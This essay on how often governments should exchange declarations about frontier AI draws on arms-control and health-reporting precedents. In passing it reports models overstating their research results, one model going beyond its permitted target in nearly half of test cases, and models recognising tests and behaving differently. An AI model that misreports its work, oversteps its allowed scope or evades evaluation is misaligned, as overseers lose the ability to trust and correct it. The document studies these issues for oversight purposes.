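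If growth in time horizons sped up by a factor of two, the doubling time would fall from four months to two, and the yearly drift would rise from a factor of 8 to a factor of 64. However, the index and the time horizon are different scales, and nobody has shown that they speed up together. It would be rash to base a reporting timetable on this calculation or to assume that the old pace will hold.

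METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, though it calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, so a declaration that listed only compute would have missed the change. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues similarly observed scores rising largely without bigger training runs.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October report found no significant speed-up in the company's own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind's newest model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational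 investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could do an important part of AI research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

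These are good reasons to doubt that AI can yet replace the people who build it, but they do less to justify keeping a yearly timetable, because a declaration can go badly out of date even if progress doesn't accelerate. If a declared quantity doubles steadily every seven months, the figure will be too low by a factor of more than three after a year.

Evidence that test scores exaggerate useful ability is more damaging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's capability index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as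 OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

These comparisons suggest that a declaration about ordinary office or research work might stay accurate for longer than one about programming or mathematics. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Hacking probably belongs with programming and mathematics, since a computer can often check whether a break-in worked. The Remote Labor Index fits this division less well, because its projects are real and messy and people judge the results, yet the best score still rose sixteenfold in about a year.

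### How two scientific bodies chose their intervals

Two international bodies that summarise AI for governments have already had to decide how often to report. Their reports are scientific surveys, not declarations by states about themselves, but the findings go out of date in much the same way.

The International AI Safety Report departed from its yearly schedule with a "Key Update" on 15 October 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025). In it, Bengio and colleagues gave figures to explain why they had not waited for the next annual report. Leading systems answered about 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam at the start of the year and about 25% by October. The exam is a collection of very hard questions from over 100 fields. The success rate of leading models at producing a working exploit for a real software flaw on the first attempt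 rose from below 10% to almost 30%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological or similar weapon.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) describes the second update, published in November 2025, as covering the past year's developments in managing the risks of general-purpose AI. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that the number of companies with risk-management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, though the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain. In it, Bengio said the aim was to provide timely updates continually. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026 (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

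Since then, Key Updates seem to have become less frequent again. The Australian department still counted two when it revised its page in June 2026, and there is no sign of a third by early December. Judging by the replay, there was at least as much to report in 2026 as in 2025. No rule requires an update once a certain amount has changed, so each one depends on the writers' judgment and on whether they have time.

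The *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also leaves open whether AI progress will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically in the years to 2030. Governments that built a single doubling time into an agreement would be relying on one of these outcomes.

The UN's panel follows the diplomatic calendar more closely. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel plans its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, which makes the first interval about ten months. It also plans thematic briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues". The safety report likewise combines a broad yearly survey with shorter documents on subjects that cannot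 wait.

### Which entries age fastest

A national declaration would contain more than test scores. The table below sorts its likely contents by how long each entry would usually stay accurate. The estimates for models and safeguards are based on what happened in 2026. The estimates for entries that change more slowly are rougher, and are based on how long construction, legislation and staff changes usually take.

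| Entry | Stays accurate for | What makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models | Weeks to months | A developer finishes a new model or releases an old one |
| Capabilities of released models | Weeks to months | A stronger model comes out, or users discover what an existing one can do |
| Safeguards | Months | A developer changes a filter or the rules on who gets access |
| Data centres | A year or more | A new site opens, or the owner replaces the chips in an old one |
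| Legal duties | A year or more | A new law takes effect |
| Contact points | A year or more | An official changes jobs |

Safeguards change more slowly than models because companies tend to keep the same general policy from one model to the next. Anthropic has blocked or limited dangerous biology and hacking requests throughout the Fable 5 series, but the details have changed more often. After releasing Fable 5, the company adjusted its biology filters to stop fewer harmless requests, and by November it was sending flagged hacking questions to one older model and flagged biology questions to another. A declaration could describe the policy once a year, but an exact description of the filters would need updating every few months.

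How models behave without production safeguards can also change sharply. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and GPT-6 Astra was available by early November. An entry written in July about the tendency of OpenAI's best model to overstep would therefore have been too pessimistic within four months. Most of the errors in the replay instead make AI look weaker than it is.

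A data centre needs land, a power connection and a large building, so a yearly list of sites should stay reasonably accurate, with some exceptions. The AI company xAI, for example, said it brought its first large site in Memphis into operation in about four months in 2024. The list would also give only a rough idea of what a site could do, because the owner can install faster chips in the same building, and outsiders can't tell from the building whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The entries on biological laboratories under the BWC have the same weakness.

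Legal duties are easier to report because a new statute normally takes months to pass and sets a date when it takes effect. Other governments can read it in the meantime. But informal pressure on companies can change within days, so a list of statutes would not fully describe how a government controls its frontier developers.

A contact point is the office or official that another government should call about an AI incident. It rarely changes, but when it does, such as when an official leaves, the old entry immediately becomes useless in a crisis. A list of data centres that omits one new site, by contrast, is still mostly right. Governments would do better to name an office than a person, and to correct the entry as soon as it changes, even if such changes are rare.

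### What the case against a yearly declaration assumes

The entries that go out of date quickly are a serious problem only if states exchange information to show one another what they can currently do, if AI capabilities change enough within a year to alter another government's decisions, and if that government has no more recent source.

Existing exchanges do much more than report current capability. The Vienna Document's lists of authorised strengths give little idea of how well a brigade could fight on a given day, and the defence plans and budgets exchanged under it concern intentions more than present strength. At the December meetings, officials learn whom to ask about an odd figure and notice when a state fails to file. Russia's refusal to file for 2023 was informative whatever the figures would have been. A yearly AI declaration might give governments similar benefits even if its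 list of models were badly out of date, because each government would at least have to ask its companies what they were doing and explain the answer to others.

That is a good argument for a yearly exchange of some kind, but not for including capability scores in it. The meetings, policy statements and contact lists would work just as well without scores that may be wrong within months. But leaving capability out altogether would not solve the problem either, because the fear of misjudging another country's frontier models was a main reason for wanting the exchange. A declaration that covered only laws and buildings would do little to ease that fear.

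The United States government changed its decisions about AI at least twice in the middle of 2026, and neither change could have waited until the next January. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the government told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of national security concerns about the models' hacking abilities. It then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model.

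These were decisions by a home government about its own companies, and it is less clear what a foreign government would have done differently. A foreign defence ministry that plans its budget once a year may need only the trend. It could take the January figure, apply a doubling time and get a tolerable estimate for December without another report. Most of the individual scores in the replay would not have changed its plans, and a score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, is unlikely to affect any defence decision.

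Extrapolation works well enough for gradual change, but it would have failed for Mythos Preview. The model's jump in ability to exploit software flaws came about seven months ahead of the trend. A ministry relying on the trend would have expected that capability to arrive in November, but Anthropic already had it in April. A government with vulnerable networks needs to learn of such a jump in time to repair them. Capability can therefore change enough within a year to alter other governments' decisions, though probably only in a few areas, most obviously hacking and biology.

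For released models, the assumption about fresher sources is the weakest of the three. A foreign ministry can learn what Fable 5.2 can do by reading the system card on the day of release, looking up independent test results, and in many cases buying access and running its own tests. Even Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview was public. A yearly declaration about these models would mostly repeat public information, and few officials would rely on it once they had something newer.

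Public access still has limits. A foreign tester who asks Fable 5.2 about biology or hacking may get an answer from a weaker model, and so underestimate what the developer could do with the filters removed. METR can avoid some of this problem because companies give it special access. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and a second version of the model, which OpenAI called "railfree". A foreign government would have to rely on what the company or METR chose to publish.

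Published reports can also be vaguer than the private ones behind them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the company was to a factor of 2. METR also had to leave most of the evidence it found most informative out of its own assessment of Anthropic, because Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers catch up. A company would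 have at least as much reason to withhold such evidence from a rival state.

A declaration could add most by covering internal models, which foreign governments cannot test or read about. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. These observations became public on 9 November, when Anthropic released the model. For at least 47 days, Anthropic and its evaluators had information about frontier capabilities that foreign governments could not get from public sources.

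Other governments would rarely have learned of a model before its release from a yearly declaration. If release dates fall at random through the year, a snapshot on 1 January has only about a 13% chance (47 days out of 365) of falling within a model's 47-day internal period. If the developer kept the model in-house for six months, the chance would still be only about half. With the BWC's delay of three and a half months, a declaration covering a model in its 47-day internal period would reach other governments after the model was public.

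## Shorter intervals and continuous reporting

More frequent declarations would reveal more internal models before their release. If states reported quarterly instead of yearly, the chance that a reference date fell within a 47-day internal period, like that of Claude Mythos 5.2, would rise from 13% to about 52%. With a reporting delay of 15 days, a quarterly report would arrive before the release only if the reference date fell in the first 32 of the 47 days, which would happen in about 35% of cases. Monthly reports with the same delay would always arrive before the release, because any 32 days in a row include the first day of a month.

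States can also exchange information without fixed intervals, either by keeping a shared record and amending it whenever an entry changes, or by giving an observer standing access to the places where changes would happen. Both methods have a long history in nuclear arms control.

### New START's shared record

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. These limits made it more than a CBM, but a CBM could use the same method of exchanging information.

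Within 45 days, each side had to give the other complete data on its missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, including their locations and a unique identifier for every missile and bomber. If Russia then moved a missile from a base to a storage site, it had five days to send a notice giving the missile's type, identifier and new location, and the date of the change. The notice went from Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Moscow to the American one in Washington, where officials could update that entry without changing the rest of the record. The treaty's annex, which the US Defense Department has published, set a standard format for each kind of notice. The sender had to fill in every field not marked "If Applicable".

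Both sides also restated all their data within 30 days of the end of each six-month period. Without the notices, this information would have been one to seven months old, with an average of four. The notices cut the delay for most changes to a few days. The full restatement was still useful because each side could compare it with the record it had built from the notices and ask about any differences.

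The United States and Russia had exchanged 25,449 notices under New START by 1 February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in an American law journal. That is an average of nearly six a day over twelve years.

The five-day rule did not apply to warhead numbers. If Russia put extra warheads on a missile on 2 March, they would first appear in the data for 1 September, which could arrive at the end of that month. Other notices gave some clues in the meantime. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) gives the example of a Russian submarine going into long-term maintenance, whose warheads no longer counted as deployed once its missiles were removed.

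### What happened when the notices stopped

President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, and a week later Russia stopped sending the notices. The Arms Control Association quotes a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying that Russia had ended "all forms of notifications, all data exchange, all inspection activities". Inspections had been on hold since March 2020, at first because of the pandemic. The United States withheld its six-monthly data in March 2023 but published the totals in May, and it stopped its notices on 1 June.

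While both sides complied, the absence of a notice was good evidence that an entry was still accurate, but after 28 February 2023 it was no longer evidence of that. Russia's last declaration gave 1,549 deployed warheads as of 1 September 2022, one below the limit. The State Department was highly confident that Russia had not greatly exceeded the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought it might have been slightly over the warhead limit for parts of the year. It acknowledged that resumed reports and inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty.

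A declaration that was 28 months old by the end of 2024 could still help to rule out a large build-up, because missile forces, like brigades, grow slowly. A quantity that doubled every four months would have grown 128-fold in those 28 months.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. After six months, there was no replacement and no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

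### Remote monitoring at nuclear sites

The New START record depended on each state to report its own changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies less on such reports because it leaves its own instruments in nuclear facilities.

One of these is an electronic seal, which continuously sends pulses of light through a fibre-optic cable looped through the lid of a container or the door of a store. If someone opens the loop, the seal records the date and time. Nearby cameras take pictures at short intervals. Where the state allows remote transmission, the equipment sends the seal's log, the pictures and data on its own condition to the agency over an encrypted link, commonly once a day.

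The agency's information is therefore about a day old, and nobody at the facility has to decide whether opening the store was worth reporting. However, the instruments cover very little. A seal can show that a container stayed shut, but not what engineers are designing in the next building.

A state can also end the access. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA recordings from some of the agency's monitoring equipment, although the cameras kept running. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras. Iran could have filled the first gap by handing over the stored recordings later, but not the second, because the removed cameras were no longer recording.

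### Quarterly reporting on AI

The United States government came close to collecting quarterly information about frontier models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American companies to notify it within 15 days of the end of each quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The department would then send questions about matters such as safety test results and how the company protected its model from theft, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had reported once but had nothing new to add would have to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters.

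The proposal was based on an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

A hypothetical example shows what the rule could have caught. Suppose a developer finishes a model's main training in February and starts using it internally. In mid-May, further training and better tools enable the model to break into well-defended networks. The developer releases it in September.

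The Commerce Department would probably have known about the model before its training began, because companies had to report their plans. This is an advantage over a declaration that covers only the past. But the next notice after the change in May would have been due on 15 July, and the test results might have arrived in mid-August, three months after the model gained the ability, though still before its release. The department would also have had to ask the right question, because reporting depended on the amount of computing rather than on what the model could do. The proposal did not provide for telling other governments.

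California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must do so every three months, unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule. The law also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

This would narrow the gap that a yearly declaration leaves. If the imaginary developer assessed its model again in June, the office could learn of the new ability that summer. But if the developer did not test for the ability, it would have nothing to summarise. The law also exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so a foreign government could not obtain them that way.

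### Proposals for continuous reporting between states

Proposals for continuous monitoring between states tend to focus on chips and data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a regime in which companies would notify their own government before a frontier training run, and auditors of the largest data centres would receive ongoing, anonymised reports on how customers used the chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor whether each country's system worked. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

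An auditor could check the usage reports by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Other governments would mostly have to rely on the international agency's judgment, though Belfield also envisages trial inspections of data centres.

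Research published in 2025 further developed the idea of monitoring hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, considers security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and information from people such as whistleblowers. These methods could let states check one another's compliance without waiting for a declaration, but many of the devices do not exist yet or still need thorough testing. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of training runs, and the parties would verify the limits by tracking chips and checking how they were used.

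These checks could make it much harder for a state to train a very large model in secret, but they would probably miss the changes to the imaginary model in May. Further training can need far less computing than the original run, and better tools may need almost none, so the auditors might see no difference in how busy the chips are.

Belfield assumes that growth in computing power will keep driving AI progress, and acknowledges that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for the scheme. Since then, METR has found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up. Governments could still use chip monitoring to check a declaration of large training runs, but they would need another source of information about what the models can do.

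Test results would be more useful for that. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) proposes that states exchange the results of red teaming and evaluations, starting with the countries that signed an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Results can show what a model does, with less risk of revealing how its developer built it. States could also hold joint red-teaming exercises, much as they hold diplomatic war games today.

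Shoker and colleagues do not say how often states should exchange test results. If governments exchanged results every month for the most capable internal models, the new hacking ability could appear in the end-of-May report. That would require an agreed test of hacking ability, access to the model, and a developer willing to repeat the test after each substantial change to the model. Even then, as Shoker and colleagues warn, tests give only a partial view of what a model can do.

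### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator who stays inside a company can look for things that no agreed test covers. Until 2026, evaluators mostly got only short visits or access to a model that was almost ready for release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. But METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview by then, so the report was already dated when it came out.

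In October, Anthropic began giving METR standing access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

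METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

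Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use. The team wants to find out whether the models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. It may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce staff can use at least one internal-only model, read raw model reasoning and review some of OpenAI's private evaluations. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

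These terms fall short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot plausibly meets a separate pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In that accord, companies made the much easier promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

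### What standing access adds

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses some of the worst risks. A model could cause harm during internal use long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether monitoring covers everywhere the model runs and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. According to Apollo Research, tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development.

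Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the argument is still convincing. A form might contain the entry "the company monitors internal use" every year, while an evaluator on site could look at the logs and find that one team's agents run outside the monitoring. With the imaginary model, an engineer might mention over lunch in May that it had started breaking into test networks nobody expected it to enter. The evaluator could then ask to see the records and run more tests, even if governments had not agreed on a reporting category for that ability.

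This would depend partly on luck. Six people cannot follow everything a large AI company does, and staff may not volunteer bad news. An evaluator with standing access can spend weeks on one question and miss a change elsewhere. Some periodic testing would therefore still be useful, even at a company with evaluators on site.

### From a private evaluator to a foreign government

A foreign government learns what an evaluator has found only if someone passes it on. If Transluce found the new hacking ability in an internal-only model, it could tell OpenAI and the board's committee but could not publish the result, so a foreign defence ministry would learn nothing from the evaluation. METR has more freedom to publish what it finds at Anthropic, but a public report takes time to write and review, and Anthropic can remove some of the technical details.

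Anthropic gives evaluators deep access partly because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, such as commercially sensitive details of compute and training. It can show METR these details because METR agrees to keep much of what it sees confidential.

The IAEA also handles secrets, but it works for states. Its inspectors can keep a plant's design secret while the agency reports its conclusions to its 35-country Board of Governors. AI evaluators could report conclusions in a similar way if governments and companies agreed. They might confirm to other states within a few days that an internal model had crossed an agreed threshold for hacking ability, without handing over the model, the tests or the evidence.

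The recipients would also have to trust the evaluator. If an American company chose to admit an American evaluator, China might doubt the evaluator's findings, particularly reassuring ones. The United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese evaluator at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Teams with members from both countries might be more credible, but they would give each government reason to fear that the other was using the team to spy on its companies.

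## How event-triggered reporting works

Governments can also get prompt reports without placing an evaluator inside a company. Under event-triggered reporting, a state promises to report when a defined event occurs or is planned, and need not report at other times. The Vienna Document's notices of large military exercises work this way.

### Planned acts, thresholds and incidents

How early a report can arrive depends on the kind of event that triggers it.

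States can announce a planned act, such as the release of a new model, in advance because someone decides when it will happen. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for access to frontier models before release. Developers would give the government up to 30 days with each covered model, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). A government with that much warning could tell other states about a release before it happened. But to avoid giving notice, a developer might call its release a limited preview, much as an army can call an exercise a snap one.

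When the trigger is a threshold, the report has to wait for a measurement. Suppose states agreed on a test of hacking ability and a score that would trigger a report. If an internal model reached that score, its developer would tell its government, which would tell the others. If the developer ran the test every eight weeks, and the result took two weeks to check and pass on, other governments would learn of the ability two to ten weeks after the model gained it.

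An incident report has to wait until someone detects the incident. For example, a company may discover the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy) months later or never, because a competent thief tries to leave no trace. Reporting deadlines usually start at detection, so they cannot shorten the delay before it.

### Why a triggered report can be worth more

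Reports triggered by change can keep a recipient better informed than the same number of reports sent on a schedule. The gain can be calculated exactly for one simple kind of quantity.

In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) compared resetting a drifting system to zero at fixed intervals with resetting it only when it drifts past a set limit. The same calculation applies to reports, because each report resets the recipient's error to zero.

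The reported quantity can be modeled as Brownian motion, which means that it moves at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, and that its past movements don't affect its future ones. In units where its variance grows by 1 each month, its squared distance from the starting point averages t after t months. The recipient uses the last reported value until a new one arrives.

If reports come every T months, the mean squared error rises linearly from 0 to T between reports, so it averages T/2.

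Under event-triggered reporting, the state reports whenever the quantity has moved up or down by an amount a since the last report. The squared distance grows by 1 a month on average and equals a² when the state reports, so the average wait between reports is a² months. If a² = T, the two methods produce the same number of reports over the long run.

Under the second method the recipient's error always lies between −a and a. It is most often near zero, where each report returns it, and its probability density falls in a straight line on both sides until it reaches zero at −a and a. The density is therefore (a − |x|)/a², and the mean squared error is

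(2/a²) × (a⁴/3 − a⁴/4) = a²/6 = T/6

The mean squared error with the trigger is a third of T/2, the error with a fixed schedule. If the state sends one report a year on average, the error is 2 with the trigger and 6 with a fixed schedule. A state on a fixed schedule would have to report every four months to reduce its error to 2. Åström and Bernhardsson also give a larger ratio, 4.7, but the two machines in that comparison differ in how they correct errors as well as when.

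The trigger does better partly because, even when no report comes, the recipient learns that the quantity is still within *a* of its last reported value. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* proves that, for a single quantity of this kind, no other rule with the same average number of reports does better.

The advantage shrinks if a state reissues its whole declaration each time its entries, taken together, have changed enough. With n entries that wander independently, the ratio falls from 3 to 1 + 2/n, which is only 1.2 for ten entries. A state would do better to send a separate notice for each entry, as the United States and Russia did under New START.

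AI reporting lacks three things that the calculation takes for granted.

One requirement of event-triggered reporting is constant measurement. Åström and Bernhardsson show that frequent checks are almost as good if the time between checks is much shorter than the average time between reports. A developer that runs its full set of tests only on major new models does not meet this condition, because those models may come every few months, about as often as the reports would.

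The calculation also leaves out reporting delay. A delay of d months adds d to the mean squared error under both methods. With one report a year on average and the BWC's delay of three and a half months, the error would be 5.5 with the trigger and 9.5 without it, so the trigger's advantage would fall from a factor of 3 to about 1.7.

Finally, event-triggered reporting depends on states being honest. A state that crosses a threshold without reporting it may mislead others more than one that reports once a year, because they take its silence as evidence that little has changed. Under a yearly schedule, they at least know that the information is old.

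AI capabilities also differ from Brownian motion because they have mostly risen. If a capability doubled exactly every four months, a state that reported each doubling would send a report every four months, so the trigger would have no advantage over a fixed schedule. A trigger helps with changes that nobody could predict, such as Mythos Preview's jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. States might therefore require a notice when a capability departs from its expected trend by an agreed amount, and report the trend itself in the yearly declaration.

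### The nuclear accident convention

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a treaty that requires faster warning.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident at a reactor or another listed facility releases radioactive material or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to, and it must be potentially significant for another country's radiological safety. A state therefore has to report even if no one abroad has been harmed yet.

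The state must notify the countries that may be affected and the IAEA "forthwith", a word to which the treaty attaches no number of hours. This first message gives the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. The state then promptly sends what it knows about other matters, including:

- the facility and the established or assumed cause
- the composition and quantity of the release
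- the weather and the results of environmental monitoring
- the protective measures it has taken or plans to take.

The reporting country must provide only the information it has at the time, then add to it at appropriate intervals as the emergency develops. Each country also keeps a contact point available at all hours.

This two-step procedure would suit AI incidents. A company that finds its model weights on someone else's server will not know on the first day who took them or how. If the first report had to include that information, the company could not send a warning until it had investigated.

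Under the convention, the state where the accident happened makes the key judgment of whether a release could matter abroad. The convention's list covers reactors wherever they are, but not nuclear weapons. Notification is voluntary for accidents outside the list.

Serious accidents have been rare, so there are few cases to judge the system by. Japan began informing the IAEA about the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, the day the earthquake and tsunami struck. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106, but no state reported an accident. Measurements pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant there was the source. The concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger health, so the responsible state could argue that the convention did not require a report.

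Other countries found out about the 1986 and 2017 releases because their instruments detected radioactive material that had drifted across borders. A dangerous internal AI model emits no comparable signal, so foreign governments would depend much more on the developer's report.

### The International Health Regulations

The nuclear convention's drafters knew roughly what a nuclear accident looks like. Health officials have a harder problem, because the next dangerous disease may be one nobody has seen before.

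The International Health Regulations of 1969 covered six diseases. By 1981 they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to the Pan American Health Organization's release *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). SARS was not on the list when it emerged in China in late 2002 because it was a new disease.

The 2005 revision extended the duty to any event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern. To decide whether an event qualifies, officials use a decision instrument, a flowchart in Annex 2 of the regulations. It asks four questions:

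- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* lists four diseases that require notification in all circumstances: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.

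This combines a short list, which an official can apply in a minute, with questions that can cover new kinds of event. An AI instrument could do the same. Theft of a frontier model's weights might always be notifiable, while general questions about severity and spread would cover kinds of incident the drafters had not imagined. Answering the questions takes more judgment, though, and two honest officials may answer them differently.

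*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that the regulations give national authorities 48 hours to assess an event and, if it qualifies, another 24 hours to notify WHO. A state that used all of this time would notify WHO three days after the news reached its national authorities. The article predicted that more of the delay would arise locally, before the news reached them. National authorities also have 24 hours to respond when WHO asks them to verify a report.

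Later evidence from Africa supports this prediction. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 outbreaks that countries in WHO's African Region reported for 2024. Once a health facility had seen the first case, the news reached the national level within a day in 73.5% of outbreaks. But the first case had reached a facility within the target of less than three days in only 39.8%. For Marburg virus disease, a relative of Ebola, reaching a facility took 18 days. The study relied on questionnaires filled in by the countries themselves, and it measured steps inside each country, not when WHO was notified.

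The evidence on that last step is thinner. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reports continued delays in notification and verification in 2023 but gives no figures. According to *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), WHO sent states 255 requests to verify reports of health events in 2025, and states answered 61% within 24 hours. That figure covers only replies to WHO's requests, so it does not show how often states met the deadline for notices they sent on their own initiative.

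In a survey in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, 89% of national focal points, the offices that deal with WHO, considered the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO reasonable. However, 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before sending a notice. In a newer survey, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 5% said they had at some point decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true share is probably higher, since few officials will admit in a questionnaire to having withheld a notice.

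### What silence means

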